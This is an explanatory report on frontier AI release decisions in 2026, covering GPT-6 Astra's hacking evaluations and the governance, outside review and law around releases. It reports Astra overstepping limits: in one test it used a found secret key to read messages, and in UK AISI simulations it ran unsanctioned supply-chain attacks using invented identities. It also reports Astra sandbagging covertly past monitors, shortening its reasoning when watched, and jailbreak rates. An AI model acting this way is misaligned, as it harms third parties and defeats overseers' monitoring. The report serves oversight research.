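After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Once someone opened a web file in the browser, the attack could escape the browser's isolation and run commands on the computer. Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the operating system.

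Irregular, an outside firm, also found a large improvement, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm's report, describes 226 challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, though none of the seven hardest, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It also ran its own code inside a common browser, but the testers had turned off part of the browser's isolation, and a complete attack on an ordinary setup would have needed another exploit to escape the isolation.

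A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities matches the first criterion. It is debatable whether the published tests show this, because OpenAI's experts demonstrated such exploits on two hardened systems and Irregular on none. The results may differ because of the targets each team chose or the time and computing power it allowed. OpenAI chose the rating that required stronger safeguards, which suggests it was cautious about the rating but is not evidence that the safeguards were good enough.

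### The case for releasing it

OpenAI argued that Astra was much harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the filters that protect the public version.

The gap probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the attacks to break earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program it had not used to generate training data, to test how well Astra resisted unfamiliar attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that changed their approach during a conversation.

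Even so, 91.5% is not very high for a single layer of protection. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 36% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and about an 83% chance in 20. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be 93% in five attempts. Training had therefore slowed attackers considerably, but OpenAI still needed its filters and bans to stop the persistent ones.

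The filters had not improved as much. OpenAI found that the AI model making the final decision on whether to block an answer performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, an older and less capable model. Even if the same share of harmful requests gets past the filters, each one is more dangerous when the model answering it is better at hacking.

For accounts that seemed risky, OpenAI made Astra refuse most of the requests it normally allows that could serve either attack or defence. It also monitored a wider span of these users' activity, since an attacker can split an operation into pieces that each look harmless. Both measures depend on OpenAI noticing the attacker, so someone with a new account and no suspicious history would face only the ordinary limits.

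OpenAI's automated attackers found some new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Jailbreaks the company already knew about produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. Four private firms also tried to get past the safeguards, and they had more information than an ordinary user would about why an attempt had been blocked. None found a jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the work.

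That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not name the firms or publish how many hours they spent, so outsiders can't estimate how rare successful jailbreaks are. The system card also doesn't report a test of Astra's misuse safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute did test GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts found a universal jailbreak for hacking. It couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Repeating that test on Astra would have been more useful than running another capability benchmark.

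The Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model could do damage without a malicious user, so OpenAI also added misalignment monitoring, which looks for actions that the user didn't authorise. It checks Astra's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Because it runs while the model is working, some harm may happen before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause certain requests that software sends to OpenAI one at a time, because it can't link them into a single conversation.

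### Daybreak

OpenAI's vetted-access programme for cybersecurity is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after proving who they are. Those who qualify for the Daybreak Blue level get fewer refusals when doing authorised defensive work, but each person must turn on extra account security.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue later. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

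Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real) with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For requests to attack a system to test its defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of requests that went beyond the programme's intended scope.

The ordinary safeguards therefore removed most of the exploit-writing ability for users who asked for it directly. These figures show how valuable a stolen Daybreak account would be, which is a good reason for the extra account security. They don't measure how much of the ability a determined attacker could recover with a jailbreak.

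The restrictions also hindered defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like these write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it is about to get around a restriction, a monitor reading the chain of thought can catch it. This works less well if the model can choose what to write there, or doesn't need to write out its reasoning at all.

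Astra can do more of both. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following arbitrary rules about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one example, the researchers told Astra to think about something other than the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the correct answer. In UK AISI's version of the test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

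UK AISI also measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved problems that take a person about 31 minutes with a 50% success rate, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that take under four minutes. Some of this increase could come from problems that Astra had seen in training.

These abilities matter most for misbehaviour that isn't visible in a model's actions. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading only its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks, even though OpenAI hadn't told it to hide. But a monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack, because breaking into a server looks suspicious whatever the model writes beforehand.

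Deliberately doing badly on a test is different, because the only visible action is a wrong answer. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor checking its reasoning for signs of underperformance flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had held back, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. On a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's underperformance. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

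This hardly affects the hacking rating, since deliberately underperforming would have made Astra look less capable than it was, and OpenAI had already given it the highest rating. It matters more for the biology rating, which OpenAI set below Critical because Astra scored below the thresholds on four tests, such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function. Nothing suggests that Astra held back on those tests, and it underperformed in the experiments only because OpenAI told it to. But OpenAI could no longer rely on its monitors to detect a model that did hold back.

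One reassuring result is that Astra could not secretly work through a problem that required written reasoning. When researchers asked it to solve hard maths problems on the side while it wrote software, a monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work.

### Did Astra behave well because it knew it was being tested?

To estimate how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol use simulated tools to continue 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read workplace messages without asking.

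Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence against that explanation, but the check could only catch signs that appeared in the written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at leaving things out of its reasoning.

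Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was less reassured. It had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, which mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

UK AISI's results were the most worrying. The institute had its own reason to study the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. To test Astra, the institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It then checked whether the model attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people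 will install.

When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects, invented identities, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it carried out attacks in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

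The second figure shows that clear instructions help a great deal. But 2 in 500 is still a lot if a company runs thousands of such exercises, and users often forget to say what a model may not do. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was right that the environment was fake, the results would be weaker evidence about real use. UK AISI noted, though, that models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

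These findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked planted targets in more than half of the runs and Astra never did. That test had only two kinds of target, both inside the exercise's own infrastructure, so Astra might have learned to leave such systems alone without learning to respect the limits of tasks in general. On September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date.

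### Did the release meet OpenAI's own standard?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI listed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and encrypted model weights, and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet have them.

OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its rule, since it had specified its controls and had not yet confirmed the rating. But it specified the controls the same week it needed them, and didn't publish a standard they had to meet. In practice, the rule allowed development to continue wherever the new controls were in place, although it had sounded like a requirement to stop completely.

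Before release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders and its Safety Advisory Group decided that they did, based on an internal report containing details that are withheld because they would help attackers. The standard is so vague that nobody outside OpenAI can show that the evidence fell short of it, but outsiders can still judge the quality of the published evidence.

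The evidence on misuse is fairly good. Astra refused far more jailbreaks than its predecessor, ordinary users got little help with exploits, and four outside firms found no severe way around the safeguards. The main gaps are that OpenAI did not detail how hard those firms tried or estimate how much risk remained.

The evidence about unauthorised actions is much weaker. OpenAI calls Astra's alignment the main protection against such actions and monitoring the second. But the best evidence of good alignment comes from tests that Astra sometimes recognised as tests, and UK AISI found serious misbehaviour in a different kind of test. Monitoring had also become less reliable. OpenAI replied that the monitoring failures came mostly from experiments in which it told Astra to evade detection, and that Astra was still less likely than Sol to break security rules. That would be a reasonable argument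 for replacing Sol with Astra if the two were equally capable, but Astra is much better at hacking, so fewer violations could still do more harm.

A longer delay would have been useful if OpenAI had used it to let outside testers finish their work. Apollo had three days, and UK AISI ran out of time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks. A few more weeks might also have allowed the institute to attack the misuse safeguards, as it had for GPT-5.5. OpenAI would have lost some sales, and defenders would have waited longer for the model, though OpenAI could have given the testers in its Daybreak programme access in the meantime.

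### After the release

Outside commentary contrasted Astra's abilities with the means of controlling them. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article for the security company Socket, reported Astra's perfect ExploitBench score alongside the scope violations and monitoring gaps that independent testers had found. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the release exposed a wider problem, which is that some methods of understanding and controlling models may become less reliable as the models act more independently. Irregular, which had praised OpenAI's commitment to testing, still concluded that attackers using Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

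On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card's section on alignment to say that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere. OpenAI added that readers should weigh those tests together with the remaining failures, the signs that Astra recognized it was being tested, and the limits of monitoring. This is a fairer account of the evidence, but it would have been more useful before the launch.

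OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. It rated both High for hacking, one level below Astra, and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. A week later, it began using Astra to run always-on agents. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

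## Who can stop a release, and how does a concern reach them?

The developer's chief executive or another senior executive usually makes the final decision on a frontier release. Some boards can overrule that decision, outside evaluators can publish their disagreement, and a few government bodies have legal powers over a model. Whether any of them acts depends largely on hearing about a problem in time.

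### The line of decision inside each company

At OpenAI, staff put the results of capability tests into a Capabilities Report and the evidence on safeguards into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads both and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group, so the group can't delay a launch by withholding its advice.

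OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. Short terms may bring in fresh opinions, but a member who keeps recommending delays isn't guaranteed a second term.

The board has more formal power to stop a release. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. But the framework doesn't require the board's approval before a launch, so directors would have to notice a problem and act quickly.

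At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They normally send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it, but the board and the Trust must themselves approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

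Anthropic requires two people to decide, which seems to give the officer a veto, but it doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's doesn't explicitly give the board the power to reverse their decision. Anthropic's directors could still replace a chief executive they no longer trusted, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch.

When Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports, the officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. A significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis, but the policy does not describe a full round of internal review for that analysis.

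At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessment under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. They rate the model's risk before safeguards. After safeguards are added, a wider group of reviewers considers the remaining risk, and either executive can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta also makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, so that officer probably makes the final decision. Meta's board oversees compliance in general but has no stated role in individual releases.

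Google leaves the decision to an internal governance body. The February 2025 version of its framework gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Outsiders can't tell from these examples whose refusal would stop a release, or whether one council could overrule another.

| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule |
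|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff; the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit power; the board and the Trust must approve some reports |
| Google | Staff | An internal governance body | Not specified |
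| Meta | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk | The Chief AI Officer or the Director | No stated role for the board in a particular release |

### How an employee's objection travels

A tester at Anthropic who thinks a draft Risk Report exaggerates how well the filters work can say so in the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive that feedback with the report and must pass it on to the board and the Trust. An objection can therefore reach the board even if both executives reject it, although the executives have usually made their decision by then.

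The tester can also file a formal complaint, anonymously or by name, if the company may have broken its own policy. Staff can choose who receives it from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, the options include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to give the board quarterly updates on all such complaints, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

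Anthropic revised its policy on non-compliance and retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option should help because someone who notices a missing test may not know whether it was required, and may be reluctant to accuse colleagues before finding out.

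Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report concerns. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so they could notice if the public version were misleading.

The formal channel's weakness is that it covers only breaches of the policy. Now that Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause, an employee may think a release is too dangerous even though it breaks no rule. That employee would have to use the feedback process or persuade a director. Under an older, stricter policy, the employee could have reported the release as a violation.

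OpenAI's channel is slightly broader, because employees can raise concerns about how the company implements its framework as well as about possible violations. They can also request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. Without such access, most employees would have no way to know that the group had advised against something.

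Meta has a general whistleblower policy and is developing a protocol for its AI framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and Meta plans to protect those who report in good faith or refuse to do something unlawful. But all reports will end up with the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, as well as an internal governance team, so a complaint about a release would go to the two people most likely to have approved it. Anthropic's rule for complaints about its own officer avoids this problem, and Meta could easily copy it.

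California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, adds a protection that a company can't remove by changing its own policy. Developers may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a responsible person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learned that the filters were off would have to look to other laws for protection.

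### Should companies judge their own tests?

Each of these companies gains from a release, and its own employees decide whether the evidence is good enough to allow it. They also choose most of the tests and write the standard the evidence has to meet. This can bias the result even if no one falsifies anything. Staff may look harder for mistakes in an alarming result than in a reassuring one, or stop testing once they have an answer that allows the release.

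Companies have some good arguments for internal review. Their staff know the models best, can test unfinished versions, and can see information that would help attackers if it became public. Companies have also made decisions against their short-term interests, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and Anthropic's pause on new releases in November. These cases show that internal review can lead to such decisions, but not how often it should have and didn't, because the public rarely hears about a risk that a company wrongly dismissed.

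Anthropic writes in its policy that the best long-term approach is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. For now, Anthropic assesses itself and commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. Such a review could reveal that a report never reached the board, but it would not assess whether the report's conclusion was right.

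Anthropic also aims to have outsiders review the substance of its Risk Reports, but it requires a full review only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers.

The timing limits what reviewers can do. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, normally after the executives have approved it, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake is therefore likely to be criticising a decision the company has already made. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

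### What outside review has achieved

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an outside evaluator's conclusions depend on the access a developer gives it. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

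For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and ten business days of access to the model. METR worked without pay. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. An evaluator with final sign-off can refuse to approve a misleading summary, but readers can't see the first draft.

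In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misaligned models. Anthropic could redact the review or stop its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reported that Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions. They saw only the internal report, so they could assess its reasoning but not check most of the facts behind it.

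METR got much deeper access for its next review, which covered AI's contribution to Anthropic's own research. This is a different risk from misuse, but the review is a good test of whether an outsider can correct a company's account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just under two, which it thought was probably an overestimate if anything, but it also conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

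METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was narrowly accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough for that difference to mean much. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The wording matters because a doubling of the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and crossing that threshold brings extra duties, including the outside review described above.

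In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so the report had understated the acceleration of R&D. Hundreds of employees were due to receive the private version of the report, and some may have objected internally, but the public learned of the discrepancy through METR.

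This was a real but limited achievement for outside review. METR published its findings on November 5, nearly four months after the date they concerned, and Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime. The public also has to take much of the argument on trust. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, particularly since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also help protect its commercial secrets.

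METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. This is much better than the October terms, because readers who know that evidence is missing can adjust for it.

METR now also has staff inside Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The article also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

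Evaluators who work on site at the developer could learn of a dispute before the launch, because they can follow a model through training and talk to the people running the tests. They can't stop the launch. Their influence comes from what they can publish, and from executives who would rather fix a problem than have it made public.

Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture doesn't rely on Anthropic for its survival, but it earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it may be less willing than a nonprofit to conclude that a leading model shouldn't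 be released. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

### What the law can block

The European Union has the strongest law of this kind. Its AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the Code define levels of risk in advance. They may release a model only once they judge each serious risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. If they don't, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

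METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns these rules into a template for a company's policy. The company would describe at least one risk level beyond its current models and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It would run quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, and a full assessment before putting the model on the market. For its most capable models, it would usually repeat the full assessment at least every six months. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

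The Code therefore commits a company to stop if it finds the risk unacceptable, but lets the company judge whether it is. The companies' own policies have the same gap, but under the Code someone else can now check the company's judgment.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so in practice it mainly has the power to correct a release, which would be of little use once people had downloaded a model's weights.

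California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can't block a release, but it can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

That last rule lets the state enforce a company's voluntary promises, but the company still chooses what to promise. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could break that policy without breaking the document that California can enforce. OpenAI also addresses the requirements separately, in its second framework. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises very little has fewer commitments it could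 violate.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

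The United States appears to have no federal law that requires a frontier model to pass a test before release. Government experts test models by agreement with the developers. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this is not a licence requirement.

The government can still stop a release by other means, as it did in June when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. According to the article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei didn't identify the models or explain what authority the government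 used, so it isn't clear whether the companies received orders or gave in to pressure.

| Rule | What it requires of a developer | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | To go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | No, the developer applies the rule itself |
| EU AI Act | To assess and reduce serious risks, and comply with the Commission's demands | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not approve launches in advance |
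| California SB 53 | To publish a framework and model reports, and report incidents | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | To publish a framework and report incidents, from 2027 | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| US federal testing | Cooperation by agreement | Not through testing alone; the government has used export controls |

Amodei proposed in November that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of AI development. Johnson reported that Amodei also suggested a new law could let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted. That would give someone outside the companies the power to stop a model before it is trained or released, which neither state law does. Without staff who could judge the evidence themselves, the centre would end up relying on the companies' reports.

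### The cryptography request

In late 2026, the US government tried to restrain AI companies by asking. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet payments and messages secret. VandeHei reported that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

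The NSA reportedly responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to the New York Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request at that point. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

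On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a request or announce a pause in the statement.

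Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also saw no immediate threat and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses.

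In the terms used for release decisions, the NSA had asked the companies to defer most of the work, but the companies' statement describes something closer to accepting it with safeguards. They may also have paused some research without announcing it.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the research is also a capability evaluation. The companies argue that they need to test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If they stopped completely, they might release a model without knowing that it could attack encryption. They also argue that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA's proposal of a small team partly answers the first argument, since that team could keep testing new models while fewer people had access to anything worth stealing, but it doesn't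 address research in other countries.

A request has some advantages over an order. The government can make a request within days, without revealing a secret weakness in a public document, and can adjust it as the companies learn more. VandeHei considered the episode smart and proactive. The companies shared their discoveries with the government before attackers were known to have them.

But a company can ignore a request, and outsiders can't check whether it complied. The government doesn't have to publish its reasons or offer a way to appeal. A request may also be less voluntary than it seems when it comes from a government whose order led Anthropic to disable two models six months earlier. Requests reach only companies that tell the government what they have found, so a developer that never tests its models for this ability would have nothing to report and no reason to expect a request.

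## What should an organisation do when a new use would raise the risk category?

Most organisations that use frontier models didn't build them. A hospital, bank or software firm buys access to a model, approves it for one purpose, and later finds that staff want it for another. The developer's sign-off covered the general product, and the developer may not know about the new use. The buyer therefore needs its own way to reconsider its approval, and so does a developer that puts an existing model into a new product.

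### Why a use has its own risk

Suppose a clinic uses a model to write appointment reminders. An intruder who takes over that system can send patients false messages, which are unpleasant but fairly easy to correct. If the clinic later lets the same model decide which patients see a doctor first, the intruder could delay someone's treatment until it is too late. The new use changes who uses the model, what it is allowed to do and how much harm a failure could do, even though the model itself is the same.

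Some of the evidence behind the first approval is more likely than the rest to apply to the new use. If tests found that the model can write exploits, that remains true wherever it is used. A finding that its filters block most exploit requests holds only while the filters stay on, and a finding about the users, such as that they are all employees on company laptops, stops being true once the organisation gives anyone else access.

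The main American standard is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation writes down a system's purpose, expected users and setting, then makes a first "go/no-go decision". It repeats this work as the context changes, and re-evaluates the business case for systems it already runs. NIST also recommends basing the decision to deploy on the risks, impacts, costs and benefits in a particular context, so a good score on a general safety test can't replace that assessment.

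### Changes that should trigger a review

| Change | Why the earlier approval may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| New users | The organisation assessed people it knew, and the new group may include attackers |
| New tools | A model that could only write text can now send messages, spend money or run code |
| More autonomy | Nobody checks each step, so an error or a hijacking can go further before anyone notices |
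| Fine-tuning | Extra training can add abilities or weaken the model's refusals |
| Relaxed safeguards | The earlier safeguard tests measured protections that the organisation has now removed |
| Published weights | Users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model |
| A new domain, such as health or security | The same mistake or misuse does more damage |

OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions covers several of these. OpenAI reviews fine-tuning, published weights and significant new features, as well as agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only its own staff use them. It also reviews minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It usually exempts models it has fine-tuned or compressed from one it has already found to be below its High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

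The rule depends on whether the earlier reports still reasonably apply. This is a better criterion than the size of the change, because removing one filter may take a single line of code and could still make a report inapplicable. But the rule only works if someone notices that a report no longer applies, and the first person able to notice is often a product manager who has a launch date to meet. An ordinary organisation could use a cruder rule, in which every change of a kind listed in the table goes to a reviewer outside the team, who can approve the harmless ones the same day.

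Small changes also add up. An assistant might get permission to read a company's code in January, run tests in March, use the internet in May and work unattended overnight in July. Each step seems minor, but by July the assistant can do much more than the one the company first approved. Reviewers should therefore compare the system as it would be after a proposed change with the system as it stood at the last full review. They should also find out when the supplier replaces the underlying model, because that can happen without the organisation asking for it.

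### How laws classify uses

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what it is for. Article 6 covers systems that are certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. It also covers systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and some kinds of police work. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before the system goes on the market.

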